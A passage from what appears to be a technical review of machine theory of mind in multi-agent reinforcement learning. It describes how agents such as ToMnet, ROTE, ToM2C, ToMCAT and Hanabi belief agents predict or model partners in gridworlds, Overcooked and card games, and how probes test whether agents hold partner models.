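For the next action, the drop in loss from 1.12 to 0.73 means that the typical probability ToMnet gave to the agent's true move rose from about 0.33 to 0.48. Almost all the improvement in predicting which objects an agent would consume came from past episodes, presumably because its preferences stay the same from one maze to the next. Its next action depends more on what it has just done. When the researchers gave ToMnet the character embedding of the wrong agent, the loss for the next action rose to 1.69, slightly worse than the 1.61 it would get by giving all five actions equal probability.

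ToMnet also revealed a pattern that its designers had missed. When they added a penalty on the amount of information in the character embedding, the embeddings of agents with sight but no memory split into two groups, one for agents that followed walls clockwise and one for agents that followed them anticlockwise.

This test showed that ToMnet could predict new agents of a familiar type. The agents came from fresh training runs, but they were of the same three types as the ones it had learned from. The researchers had also trained only 30 networks for each set of 120 agents. They made four agents from each network by relabelling the objects, so that an agent that had liked blue now liked pink.

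### Acting on a false belief

Rabinowitz and colleagues also built a maze version of the Sally-Anne test. An agent sees the blue object it wants, but must visit the star before going back for it. As the agent reaches the star, the four objects may swap places. An agent with a 5 × 5 view notices the swap only if it happens within two cells. It then becomes much less likely to turn back towards where it saw the blue object. If the swap happens further away, it turns back as before.

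Although ToMnet's input includes the whole maze and every swap, it predicted that agents would change course after a nearby swap and mostly carry on after a distant one. Its predictions were less precise about where the agent's view ended, giving distant swaps some influence on the next move when they had none. When trained on agents with different fields of view, it inferred from past behaviour how far each one could see.

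This may not amount to understanding false beliefs. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) describes a re-implementation, ToMnet-N, that also predicted agents' paths accurately in such a test. The paper attributes this to the network recognising patterns from its training data, about 10% of which showed false-belief scenarios. That can't fully explain the original result, because Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained a ToMnet on mazes where objects never swapped and got much the same predictions. A simpler rule would fit both results. Agents with a small field of view rarely respond to anything far away, so a network could learn to ignore distant objects when it predicts their next move, without representing what they believe. The blurred boundary at two cells looks more like the effect of such a rule than of a model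 of what the agent can see.

The researchers also built a version of ToMnet that predicts agents' beliefs directly. They trained the agents to output, for each object, the probability that it was in each of the 121 cells or in none of them, and trained ToMnet to predict these probabilities from the agents' behaviour. ToMnet learned that agents with a narrower view more often hold false beliefs. Rabinowitz and colleagues say the method will probably not scale, because it needs agents that reveal their beliefs during training. They add that no observer could predict an agent's beliefs about every aspect of the world.

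### How far the predictions carry

All of these experiments took place in small grids with an observer that could see everything. Each maze held only one agent, so ToMnet never had to predict an agent that was reacting to another. In a shared kitchen, a chef who walks away from the onions may be making room for a partner, and ToMnet's training would not have prepared it for that. Rabinowitz and colleagues expected that extending ToMnet to several agents would be simple, and left to future work the harder step of placing it inside an agent that has to act.

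The need for data is a harder problem. Except with random agents, each experiment used 32 million examples, in 2 million batches of 16. Mao and colleagues report a criticism by the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger, who compared ToMnet's ability to infer goals with that of a six-month-old infant. An infant who learned the same way would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day. Artificial agents can produce that many recordings because they can play continuously, but human partners can't, so the method is much better suited to observing machines than people.

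Even a large training set may not help when the surroundings change. *AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) tested an extended ToMnet on 3D animations modelled on experiments with infants. In one kind of scene, a figure jumps over a wall to reach an object. The wall then disappears, and the model has to rate how surprising it would be if the figure jumped anyway. ToMnet did reasonably well on scenes laid out like those it had trained on, but had trouble with new physical layouts and with different but related scenarios. A Bayesian inverse planner generalized better in both cases, but it had the advantage of built-in knowledge of planning, objects and physics, which ToMnet had to learn from the animations. Designers still have to choose between supplying such knowledge by hand and collecting enough recordings to cover every situation that matters.

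*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a network of this type for Overcooked. The network gives the probability of each intention on a fixed list, such as picking up an onion from the pile, and learns from labels that the game provides. Its output is easier to read than an embedding, but somebody has to write the list, as in inverse planning.

### An observer that remembers

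Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021), in *Theory of Mind From Observation in Cognitive Models and Humans*, dispensed with the large training set. Their observer uses instance-based learning, a psychological theory in which people choose by recalling similar past experiences. It stores what it sees an agent do as if it had done the same things itself. Each memory contains a position, an action and the outcome that followed. A memory's activation, meaning how easily it comes to mind, is

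A = ln( Σ (t − t′)^(−d) ) + noise, summed over the earlier times t′ at which the observer met it

With the usual decay of d = 0.5, an event from four steps ago contributes half as much to the sum as one from the last step. The value of an action is then

V = Σ pᵢ · xᵢ

where xᵢ is the outcome stored in memory i and pᵢ is the probability of recalling it, which grows with its activation. From the objects that an agent consumed, the observer infers which one it wants. In a new maze, it predicts that the agent will take the action with the highest value. The researchers used standard settings for the decay and the noise and did not fit them to the task.

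The observer watched reinforcement learning agents for 500 episodes each and then predicted their behaviour in a new maze with four objects. When the preferred object was about as close as the nearest alternative, it predicted the object correctly 60% of the time and the first step 55% of the time. When the preferred object was at least four steps further away than the alternative, these figures fell to 35% and 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. They fell partly because the agents more often took an object they did not prefer in such mazes.

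The researchers gave the same task to 198 people, who first watched 20 episodes. People's accuracy did not differ significantly from the model's at any level of difficulty, though this does not show that the two are equally good. The model was also given 25 times as many episodes, while the people could see the whole maze. Scores on a questionnaire about false beliefs, perspective-taking and nested reasoning did not predict who did well. Nguyen and Gonzalez conclude that people, like their model, predict these agents only somewhat better than chance, and suggest that models might one day advise people.

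They also tested their observer on a version of the false-belief maze test. It correctly predicted that agents which had not seen the swap would return to the old place. But it had far more help than ToMnet, since they gave it the distance to each swap and let it learn how often agents turned back at each distance. It failed with agents that moved at random, because these seldom returned to the old place and the observer inferred from this that they had seen the swap.

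A memory-based observer needs no training population, and new types of agent pose no special problem as long as they pursue some goal. But it has no prior from other agents, so it must learn about each new one from scratch.

### Behaviour written as a program

A more recent method gets its prior from a large language model. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, start from the observation that much everyday behaviour follows a script. To predict someone at a crossing, it is enough to know the rule "wait for the green light, then go", whatever the person wants or believes. Their system, ROTE, shows a language model a short record of an agent's behaviour and asks for about 30 Python programs that could have produced it. It then weights each program by Bayes' rule:

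P(program | history) ∝ P(program) · Π P(action | observation, program), multiplied over every observed step

The prior, P(program), comes from the probability the language model gave the program's text. Each program predicts one action per step, and ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others. With six possible actions and ε = 0.1, each wrong prediction makes a program 45 times less likely relative to one that predicted correctly. ROTE replaces programs that fit very badly, runs the rest on the current situation and takes a weighted vote.

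The main test used a 10 × 10 grid with coloured blocks, where agents followed one of ten scripts such as "patrol clockwise" or "carry a green block to a corner". After observing an agent for 20 steps, ROTE predicted about half of its next ten actions correctly, while a language model that predicted the actions directly got about a third right. When human players acted out the same scripts, accuracy was roughly 30% for ROTE and 18% for the language model. In a household simulator, ROTE correctly predicted which of 19 tools the agent would use next 54% of the time.

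ROTE also beat a neural network modelled on ToMnet, although this comparison is weak evidence about how well ToMnet can perform. The network trained on about 15,000 recordings drawn from ten agents, far fewer than the 32 million examples in the original ToMnet experiments. ROTE's own data needs are also hard to count, because it watches a new agent for only 20 steps but uses a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text, which Jha and colleagues note is rich in programs for gridworlds.

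Programs have a clearer advantage when the surroundings change. "Walk left until you hit a wall, then turn" works in any room. Jha and colleagues gave ROTE observations of an agent in one grid, moved the agent to another, and ran the same programs there without updating them. ROTE's accuracy fell, but it remained more accurate than every method it was compared with. Programs also make long forecasts faster. They take time to write, but once they are written, predicting each further step only requires running them.

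ROTE does worst where behaviour depends most on goals. It predicted human players' next actions about as accurately as 25 people who attempted the same predictions. It outperformed them on some repetitive scripts, such as moving in an L shape, but people were much better at predicting players who were moving all the pink blocks to a corner. In the household simulator, restricting the programs to a strict set of states and transitions lowered accuracy, and Jha and colleagues suggest that inverse planning may suit such settings better.

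People can read a program, unlike a character embedding, but the program may describe the agent incorrectly. In one published example, the language model summarised a patrolling agent's behaviour as random exploration.

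## How do cooperative agents use models of their teammates?

Most theory-of-mind models in multi-agent reinforcement learning are part of an agent and help it choose its own actions. An internal partner model is anything the agent computes about its partner for this purpose. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, sorts such models by how they represent other agents, how they learn and what the agent uses them for. This section focuses mainly on use, because a correct guess about a partner helps only if it changes what the agent does. An agent can feed the guess into its policy, or use it to decide whom to message or when to switch between ready-made strategies. It can also earn a reward for guessing well.

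For many of these agents, the learning program can look up every agent's observations and goals during training and use them as the correct answers for the partner model. During play, each agent has only its own observations. This training method works well when every partner is a program. A person's observations and goals can't be looked up, so a model meant for people has to generalize from artificial partners to people or learn from behaviour alone.

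### The partner's goal as an input to the policy

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a cheap way to obtain a partner model. The agent works out which goal would have made it act as its partner just did. They call this Self Other-Modelling. The agent has one network, f, which takes a state and two goals and outputs a probability for each action. It runs this network in two ways:

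to choose its own action: f(s_self, z_self, z_other)

to predict its partner's action: f(s_other, z_other, z_self)

Here z_self is the agent's own goal, z_other is its estimate of the partner's goal, and s_self and s_other are the same map with a different player marked as the one to move. The agent uses the same network weights to choose its own moves and to predict its partner's. After the partner moves, the agent adjusts z_other in small steps, ten per move in most of the experiments, so that its prediction gives that move a higher probability. The weights stay fixed during this search, and ordinary reinforcement learning updates them at the end of the episode. The method resembles inverse planning, with the agent's own policy in place of a hand-written planner.

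One of the test games has twelve coins in three colours on a small grid. Each of the two players has a target colour that the other can't see, and both receive the same reward at the end:

R = (coins of one player's colour)² + (coins of the other's colour)² − (coins of the remaining colour)²

A pair that collects four coins of each target colour and no others earns 16 + 16 = 32. If the pair instead collects four coins of one target colour, two of the other and two of a non-target colour, the reward drops to 16 + 4 − 4 = 16. A player who knows only its own target colour can't tell which other coins help the team.

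Agents with Self Other-Modelling earned more than all three alternatives, though less than an agent that was given its partner's true colour. In about 75% of episodes, they identified the colour correctly and kept to it until the end, usually from within the first five steps. Two of the alternatives predicted the partner's next action, which in this game was not an adequate substitute for inferring its goal. Their predictions were right about half the time, but they still picked up as many coins of the useless colour as of the partner's colour.

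The advantage shrank in a game where one player must stand on a switch to hold a door open while the other walks through. The agent had to learn both roles before it could use its own policy to interpret a partner in either one, and it needed more steps to identify the goal. This points to the method's main assumption that the partner thinks as the agent does, which would not hold for a human cook who dislikes onions, for example. Raileanu and colleagues left partners unlike the agent, and partners it had never met, to future work.

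Later research dropped the fixed list of goals. Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that many environments supply no such list, and that no single fact about another agent is always the one worth predicting. In rock-paper-scissors a player needs the opponent's next move, while in chess the position several moves ahead matters more. Their agent, MIX, therefore has four encoders. One learns to predict the other agent's next action, one its current observation, one a future state of the game, and one the agent's own future reward. The agent then combines the four outputs:

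z = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + w₃e₃ + w₄e₄

Each e is the output of one encoder, and each w holds one weight for every feature of that output. The four weights for each feature add up to 1. The agent learns the weights along with its policy, so it comes to rely on the forecasts that help in the game it is playing. The researchers report that MIX matched or beat the best earlier methods across their tasks. The tasks include poker, a chase and a football scenario with six opponents, so the results are better evidence about modelling rivals than about modelling teammates.

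*ToMCAT* (2025) applies a partner model to cooking. It gives a ToMnet's character and mental-state summaries of the teammate to a planner. The planner is a diffusion model, a type of network better known for generating images. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in small steps until a plan remains, here a sequence of 64 future observations for both cooks. A separate network works out which action leads from each observation to the next. At each step, the planner estimates the noise once without the summaries and once with them, and then exaggerates the difference:

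noise = n(plan) + ω · ( n(plan, summaries) − n(plan) )

A larger ω makes the plan suit this particular teammate more closely. The agent follows its plan until the kitchen no longer matches what the plan predicted, then replans. It made about a third as many plans this way as when it replanned at every step, and scored roughly the same.

The researchers tested the agent in an Overcooked kitchen with a counter down the middle. They trained agents with seven sets of priorities, including those of a cook, a server and a follower that sometimes gets in the way. Each episode lasted 200 steps, and each soup earned 20 points. With a known partner, the agent received four past episodes in which an agent with its own priorities had played with that kind of teammate. With an unknown partner, it built its summary from the first 100 steps of the current episode. The table shows the average team score.

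| What the agent had | Known partner | Unknown partner |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with no extra information | 10.9 | 10.6 |
| Planner with the agent's own priorities | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| Planner with own priorities and partner summaries | 23.5 | 12.5 |
| Reinforcement learning policy (trained with that kind of partner in the first column only) | 42.0 | 10.4 |

The partner model raised the score from about 0.7 soups per episode to 1.2 when the agent knew its partner. With an unknown partner, it made no significant difference, and an agent that attended only to its own job scored slightly higher on average. A lack of data about the partner may not fully explain this, since the ToMnet had needed only about 40 steps of past behaviour to reach its best accuracy at predicting a teammate's next action. The test was also easier than real life because each teammate used a policy that had already trained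 with an agent with the same priorities as the ToMCAT agent.

### Deciding whom to tell

Agents can also use models of their teammates for communication. *ToM2C* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) studied teams of sensors that rotate to track moving targets. Each sensor sees only what is close and unobstructed, and if two turn to the same target, another may go uncovered. The sensors could broadcast everything they see, as in some earlier systems, but this uses a lot of bandwidth.

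In ToM2C, each sensor first estimates which targets a teammate can see, based on the teammate's position and orientation. It then estimates the probability p that the teammate will choose each target. During training, the program knows the teammate's real choice g, which is 1 for a chosen target and 0 for any other, and the penalty for each target is

L = −[ g · log p + (1 − g) · log(1 − p) ]

A second penalty of the same form trains the estimate of what the teammate can see. Another network uses both estimates to decide which teammates to message. Each message contains the probabilities the sender assigns to the receiver's choices. If the sender predicts that the receiver will take targets 2 and 5, for example, the message gives those targets high probabilities. The receiver adds up these messages and weighs the total against what it sees and what it predicts the others will do.

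The network that chose the recipients tended to send too many messages. The researchers therefore ran each receiver's decision twice, with and without its incoming messages, and measured the difference between the two sets of probabilities. If the messages had barely changed the decision, they labelled the connections to that receiver as unnecessary and trained the network to cut them. The partner model predicts the policy's choices and the policy uses those predictions, so training both at once would make each keep adjusting to changes in the other. To prevent this, the researchers froze the partner model while the policy learned, then paused the policy's training to update the model.

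With four sensors and five targets, the ToM2C team scored 75. A search program that could see the whole scene scored 80, the best of the four other learning methods scored 71, and the remaining three scored about 66. In a second task, where seven agents had to occupy seven landmarks without colliding, ToM2C did much better than most of the other methods but slightly worse than one with a central coordinator. It used far less bandwidth than the three other methods in which agents communicate, because its agents send lists of probable choices, which are shorter than full observations.

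Removing ToM2C's partner model hurt team performance more than removing its messages. This suggests that the sensors benefited more from anticipating each other than from communicating. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the partner model's effect, because the messages depend on that model and removing it meant rebuilding the message system too. The sensors had also all trained together and shared a single partner model, so the experiment doesn't show how ToM2C would perform with partners it hadn't trained with.

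Actions can also carry information. In *Emergence of Theory of Mind Collaboration in Multiagent Systems* (Yuan, Fu and colleagues, 2021), each player has some private information, such as its own free hours in a game about scheduling a meeting. An agent infers its partner's private information from the partner's actions by Bayes' rule, as in inverse planning, but uses a learned model of the partner's policy instead of a planner. The agent also estimates what its partner currently believes about the agent's own private information, and uses this estimate as an input to its value function. This lets it learn to prefer an action that reveals its plan over one that is equally good for the task but doesn't. The agent models its partner's beliefs to only one level, which avoids the growing amount of computation that nested reasoning requires.

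In the scheduling game, the agents did not beat COMA, an established method without explicit beliefs. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the beliefs had too many dimensions to learn precisely. But they report a large advantage over all the other methods when they regrouped players who had trained in different teams. This result is more relevant to unfamiliar partners, because players who haven't trained together can't rely on a private code.

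### Hints in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players must think about what their partners know. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's hand except their own. They try to build five piles, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can use one of a limited number of tokens to give a hint, which must point out every card of one colour or one number in a partner's hand.

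The hint "this card is red" does not explicitly state whether the partner should play the card. But a partner who considers why a teammate would use a scarce token to give that hint may conclude that the card is the red one the team needs next. This inference requires either a shared convention or some model of each other's reasoning.

*Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi* (Fuchs, Chadwick and colleagues, 2021) gives a learning agent two levels of belief. At the first level, the agent works out its own probable cards by counting. For example, if it knows that a card is red, and the red cards it can't account for are two 3s, two 4s and a 5, then the card is a red 3 with probability 2/5. At the second level, the agent estimates what a partner believes about the partner's own hand. It assumes that the partner sees the agent's most probable hand, then repeats the counting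 from the partner's side.

Since the agent can see its partner's real cards, it can also measure how wrong the partner's estimated belief is. The researchers used this to reward informative hints:

reward = D(partner's cards, estimated belief before the move) − D(partner's cards, estimated belief after the move)

D is the distance between the real cards and the belief, summed over the hand. β sets how much this reward counts relative to the game score. Of the values tested, 2 worked best, and scores fell sharply when β was above 10. The researchers suspect that agents with such a high β used up their hint tokens describing each other's hands and neglected to build the piles.

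The table compares their agents with Rainbow, a standard deep reinforcement learning agent, by mean score when each agent played with copies of itself.

| Agent | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 20.6 | 18.7 | 18.0 | 15.3 |
| Beliefs about own cards | 21.6 | 19.8 | 17.4 | 18.9 |
| Beliefs about own cards and partners' beliefs | 21.4 | 19.8 | 19.1 | 18.5 |

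An agent with beliefs at both levels but no reward for informative hints did no better than Rainbow. Using the estimates of partners' beliefs as an input clearly helped only in the four-player game. The estimates were more useful for calculating the reward.

These beliefs also don't capture the intent of a hint, because the agent's counting uses only the hint's literal content and ignores that the partner chose it over all the others. Any convention such as "play the card I point at" has to develop in the policy during training, and an unfamiliar partner may not share it. Fuchs and colleagues describe an alternative, the Bayesian Action Decoder, which updates beliefs using the policy of the player who acted and so can draw on the reasons for the choice. But as Yuan and colleagues point out, that method in effect controls all the players as a single agent, which rules out a human partner.

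### A reward for predicting beliefs

Fuchs and colleagues pay an agent for improving what its partner believes. Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead pay an agent for knowing what the others believe. With K agents, the reward is

r = r_task − (λ/K) · Σ error in predicting the beliefs of agent i, summed over the agents

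where λ sets how much the predictions count. For this to work, the agents need beliefs that a program can read. The researchers built a layer into each policy that has to output named beliefs, such as which landmark is the target, and trained it on the true answers. The policy gets any other information it needs through a second channel. They trained this channel to carry nothing about the named beliefs, since the policy could otherwise ignore the belief layer.

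Because the prediction error is part of the reward, it also affects where the agent goes and what it does, whereas an ordinary training penalty would only have improved its guesses about the others' beliefs. The agent gains from reaching situations in which those beliefs are easy to predict, for example by staying where it can watch the other agents.

In the test game, a team of agents tries to stay close to one of two landmarks without revealing to an adversary which one is the target. The team has a signal that depends on its distance from the target, while the adversary can only watch the team. When the team received the extra reward, its average score rose from 2.21 to 2.76. When the adversary received the extra reward instead, its score rose from −15.17 to −14.01 and it headed for a landmark more decisively. The researchers call these results preliminary. They come from one simple game,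 with five training runs per version and the best settings chosen for each.

The formula also has a weakness in cooperative tasks, because it rewards the agent when others' beliefs are predictable, whether or not they are true. A partner stuck in a false belief is as predictable as one who knows the facts, so the agent has no reason to correct the mistake unless doing so also improves the task reward. The formula suits a game of deception, but in a kitchen or a rescue team, a reward for moving the partner's belief towards the truth, as in the Hanabi agent, seems better.

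### Choosing a strategy from named intentions

Named beliefs and intentions are useful because people can read and check them. Oguntola had already used them to model human players in *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind* (Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara, 2021). The players had ten minutes to search a damaged building in the video game Minecraft for 34 victims. Ten victims were critically injured and died after five minutes. These were worth 30 points each, and the others were worth 10. Using recordings of 75 missions, the researchers trained a model to predict which room or victim a player would go to next.

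The model keeps a map of what the player probably believes about the building. A neural network predicts where the player intends to go, and an ordinary path-finding program uses this to predict the player's actions. The researchers then made ten dimensions of the network correspond to ten named concepts, such as "a critical victim is in view" or "between three and five minutes have passed". Other concepts recorded what the experimenters had told the player, because some players did not know the point values or that a beep signalled a nearby victim.

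Accuracy was 73% without concepts and 84% with all ten. Removing the concepts for what the player knew lowered it to 69%, and removing the timer concepts as well lowered it to 41%, so both incomplete lists did worse than no list. The full list also relied on labels from the experimenters, and a teammate in a real rescue would seldom know what the others had been told. No agent acted on the predictions in this study, but the researchers suggest that such a model could guide help. For example, if a player walks past a door and the prediction depends mainly on "doesn't know what the beep means", the system could explain the beep.

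*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (February 2026) uses a list of intentions to choose a way of playing. Its method, TBS, starts with a pool of ten Overcooked pairs that have different habits because each trained with randomly altered rewards. The researchers then measure how similar any two pairs A and B are by swapping their members:

similarity = (score of A's first player with B's second + score of B's first player with A's second) / (A's own score + B's own score)

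If each pair delivers ten soups on its own but each mixed team delivers only four, the pairs' similarity is 8/20 = 0.4. An algorithm groups similar pairs, and the researchers train one specialist agent to work with each group.

During play, the agent must work out which group its new partner resembles. It has a general network trained on the whole pool to predict a partner's intentions, and a similar network for each group. The agent adds up the differences between each group's predictions and the general ones over the episode, and uses the specialist for the group with the smallest total. Suppose the general network gives a probability of 0.8 that the partner is about to fetch an onion. A group network that gives 0.7 adds about 0.03 to its total, and one that gives 0.1 adds about 1.15. A few steps like this are enough to separate the groups. The agent begins each episode with a random specialist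 because it hasn't yet seen its partner act.

The researchers tested TBS with ten new partners in seven kitchens and compared it with several alternatives, including a single agent trained with the whole pool. TBS matched or outperformed this agent in six of the seven kitchens when players could see everything, and in all seven when they couldn't. Its performance dropped when the researchers removed either the grouping or the choice of specialist.

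Another of their tests compared different lists of intentions. The full list of 44, which distinguished, for example, between onions in different places, did best. Shorter lists of 11 and 6 gave similar results, as did the game's six basic actions. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having specialists and a reasonable way to choose between them, rather than from the particular list of intentions.

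### Can varied partners make a partner model unnecessary?

The case against explicit partner models begins with a point of logic. A partner model m computes its output from the history h of what the agent has observed. Any policy that uses both can be rewritten as one that uses only the history:

π(a | h, m(h)) = π′(a | h)

The best policy that remembers the history is therefore at least as good as the best policy with a partner model attached. An agent that trains with enough different partners will learn to notice whatever about them affects its score, and can ignore the rest. CooT (2025) takes this approach and adapts in context, meaning that its network uses recent play with the partner to adjust its behaviour without changing its weights. This requires no handwritten list of goals and no separate model whose mistakes could mislead the policy.

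Much of the evidence fits this view, including the gains that Strouse and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues got from varied training partners. Explicit models have often brought no gain. The action predictors didn't help in the coin game, nor did nested beliefs alone in Hanabi or ToMCAT's partner summaries with unknown teammates.

The argument shows that a good policy exists, but not that training will find it. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* illustrates the problem with a 16-round game. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters, and Bob either guesses the number or passes. He earns 1 point for a correct guess, loses 1 for a wrong one and gets nothing for passing. After each round, he learns the number. Every Alice has her own code, so a Bob who hasn't played with her before has to work it out as they play.

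A blind guess is right a quarter of the time and loses half a point on average. Once Bob has seen what one letter means, guessing a different letter loses a third of a point on average, and after he has seen two, it averages zero. To do better than that, he has to remember the code and apply it later. Always passing scores 0, which is better than careless guessing, so a training process that improves step by step can easily settle on passing. A single Bob trained with all the Alices did about as well as TBS when the pool of Alices was small, but fell behind as it grew.

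The same pattern appeared in Counter Circuit, the Overcooked kitchen where it helps to pass onions across the counter. When the pool of training partners grew from 5 to 75 agents, both methods did better with 25 new partners, but TBS improved more. More variety among the training partners therefore made the partner model more useful, not redundant as the case against explicit models implies.

This result supports adapting to the partner more than it supports theory of mind. CBPR, one of the rival methods, picks its specialist by a Bayesian update. It chose the same action as the new partner's original teammate more often than TBS did, although TBS had the higher average score. The new partners were also relatively easy, since they came from the same kind of training as the pool, with randomly altered rewards, and none was human.

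Some agents fall between the two approaches. The same paper describes PECAN, which estimates the partner's skill from earlier episodes and adapts to it, and MESH, which learns several strategies from recordings of human pairs and blends them according to how well each explains the partner's recent actions. Neither needs a list of goals or beliefs, but both compute something specific about the partner. In practice, then, designers are mostly choosing how much structure to build in by hand, rather than whether to model the partner.

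Building a partner model into an agent seems to help under particular conditions. In the coin game, a hidden goal changed which actions were good, and the partner's moves revealed it early enough for the agent to use. In the game with Alice and Bob, the partners' codes conflict, so no compromise works with all of them. In Hanabi, the designers needed an explicit estimate of the partner's belief to reward hints that improve it. A partner model helps less where one sensible way of playing suits most partners. In the ToMCAT kitchen, an agent with an unknown partner did at least as well by doing its own job.

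There is less evidence from human partners. Lim, Tio and Ong found that an agent that inferred people's subtasks scored better with them than one that ignored its partner, but they did not compare it with an agent trained on varied partners. Even if the two cooperated equally well, they would differ in what they could show the human. The subtask that an explicit model infers can be displayed on a screen, but an agent that adapts through its memory alone stores what it has learned about its partner as a list of numbers that nobody can interpret.

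## How does an external predictor differ from a model inside the agent?

An external predictor shows a person what the AI will do, whereas the partner model inside an agent usually helps the AI predict the person. In the narrow space with the obstacle, the robot's internal model might estimate that the person will take the lower route. The person already knows their own route and needs to know the robot's, which Wang and colleagues built their external predictor to show.

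| | Internal partner model | External predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it models | The agent's partner, often a human | The target agent |
| Who uses its output | The agent's own policy | The human teammate |
| What it can observe | What the agent observes during play, plus the partner's goals or observations if the training program supplies them | The state of the game and both players' past actions, but nothing inside the agent |
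| What it learns to do | Help the agent earn reward, sometimes by predicting the partner | Match the actions that the target agent went on to take |
| Whether it changes the agent's behaviour | Yes, that is its purpose | Not directly |

An external predictor and a model inside the agent can use the same kind of network. In ToMCAT, a ToMnet observes a teammate and passes its summaries to the planner that chooses the agent's moves. The same ToMnet would be an external predictor if it observed the agent instead and a screen showed its predictions to the teammate.

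An external predictor may have access to more of the surroundings than the agent does, but it has less information about the agent. Wang and colleagues' predictor has to infer a chef's next move from the current state and the play so far, even when the chef has already chosen that move.

Training also penalizes the two kinds of model for different mistakes. A partner model that learns only from the team's reward can mispredict the partner without penalty as long as the team still scores. An external predictor is penalized for every action it gets wrong, even when the error has no practical effect, such as predicting that the agent will step up and then right when it steps right and then up.

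An external predictor doesn't change the agent's policy, but it can affect what the agent does by changing what the human does. Suppose a person is standing in an AI chef's shortest path to the serving counter. Arrows on the screen show the predictor's forecast that the chef will go the long way round, so the person steps aside and the chef takes the short path. The forecast would have been right if the person had stayed put, but it became wrong because the person acted on it. Recordings of games played without the display contain no such reactions for the predictor to learn from.

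### Does the agent have a readable model of its partner?

Agents without a separate partner module, if they model their partners at all, do so in their hidden layers, where a network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, between its input and its output. Researchers often search these layers with a linear read-out, or probe, which gives each possible answer k a score:

score(k) = w_k · h + b_k

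Here h is the list of activations, w_k is a set of weights, and b_k is a constant. The probe learns the weights and the constant from examples, and its prediction is the answer with the highest score. Since a probe can only weight the activations and add them up, accurate predictions mean that the network already holds the information in an accessible form.

Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) used probes to look for teammates' destinations in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* They trained three agents with MADDPG, which judges each move using every agent's observations and actions, but only during training. The agents move around a flat space with three landmarks and do best when each landmark has an agent close by and no agents collide. After 100,000 training episodes, the researchers recorded 4,000 more and trained probes to predict, at each of the 25 time steps,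 which landmark each agent would cover at the end.

Some of these probes did very well simply because the agents had developed favourite landmarks. In one training run, the team covered all three landmarks in 48% of episodes, and agent 3 covered landmark 3 in 99% of those episodes. The other two agents each covered their own favourite about three quarters of the time and swapped places in nearly all the remaining episodes.

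A probe that always answers "landmark 3" for agent 3 is therefore almost always right in these episodes, whatever activations it receives, so its score can't show whether the other two agents model agent 3. The agents had largely divided up the landmarks during training and had little need to watch each other. When the researchers paired agent 3 with two simple programs that each went straight to a fixed landmark, the team covered all the landmarks in 78% of episodes if the programs left landmark 3 free. It did so in only 5% if they left landmark 1 free and 2% if they left landmark 2 free.

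To remove the fixed preferences, the researchers shuffled the order of the agents at the start of each training episode, so an agent could no longer rely on the teammate listed second in its observation to head for a particular landmark. Probes on the first hidden layer of the shuffled agents predicted teammates' destinations with 50–70% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. The journal version, *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (2022), gives accuracies of 55–80%, which rose over the episode. Probes given the agent's raw observation or its chosen action stayed close to chance, so the first layer had made the teammates' destinations easier to read. Accuracy was lower in the second hidden layer, presumably because that layer is more involved in choosing the agent's own action.

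"Intention" overstates what these probes found. An agent's observation contains the other agents' positions but not their velocities, and the network has no memory, so it cannot tell which way a teammate is moving and must estimate the teammate's destination from current positions alone. The researchers suggest that, at the first step, the agents may predict that each teammate will go to the closest landmark. They also explain that accuracy never reaches 100% because an agent needs to predict only whether its own landmark will be free, not which teammate will go to each of the others.

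Agents with memory can learn more about a partner. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained plain recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, to play Overcooked with partners that differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and served soup. The agent had an extra action for telling its partner which job to do, so it gained by finding out what the partner was good at. At the start of an episode, probes of the agent's memory could not predict the partner's speeds, but they became more accurate as play went on. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through with one that had the opposite strengths, the agent switched the new partner to the other job and soup production recovered.

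Other agents trained with the same variety of partners but could not assign jobs. Their memories held much less information about the partner's speeds, less even than the memories of agents trained with a single partner. So a designer can't assume that every cooperative agent contains a partner model. Probes also recovered some information about speed from the single-partner agents, which had no reason to learn how partners differ, so a successful probe may not show that an agent models its partner. A fast partner probably leaves visible traces in the kitchen, such as fuller pots, which an agent can remember without modeling the partner.

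Zhang and colleagues inferred their agent's expectations without a probe, using its predictions of the game's next state. At each step, they took the change from the partner's current position to its predicted position as the expected move: up, down, left, right or staying put. The accuracy of these predictions was well above chance for AI partners and above chance for people, and the movements of people who scored higher were easier to predict. The test uses only positions, though, so a chef who waits and a chef who drops an onion into a pot both count as staying put.

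The same agent also seems to act on its estimate of a partner's skill. In one situation in the Coordination Ring kitchen, the agent holds an onion while the upper pot needs one more and the nearer pot needs two. With a well-trained partner, it usually uses the nearer pot, as though it expects the partner to bring the last onion. With a poorly trained partner, it more often walks to the upper pot and completes a soup by itself. The researchers also applied their skill probe, trained on artificial partners, to games with people. The people it placed in the most skilled group reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, but skill group and reported experience matched only loosely. Zhang and colleagues say that the agent's internal summary captures a partner's broad skill but not their specific intentions.

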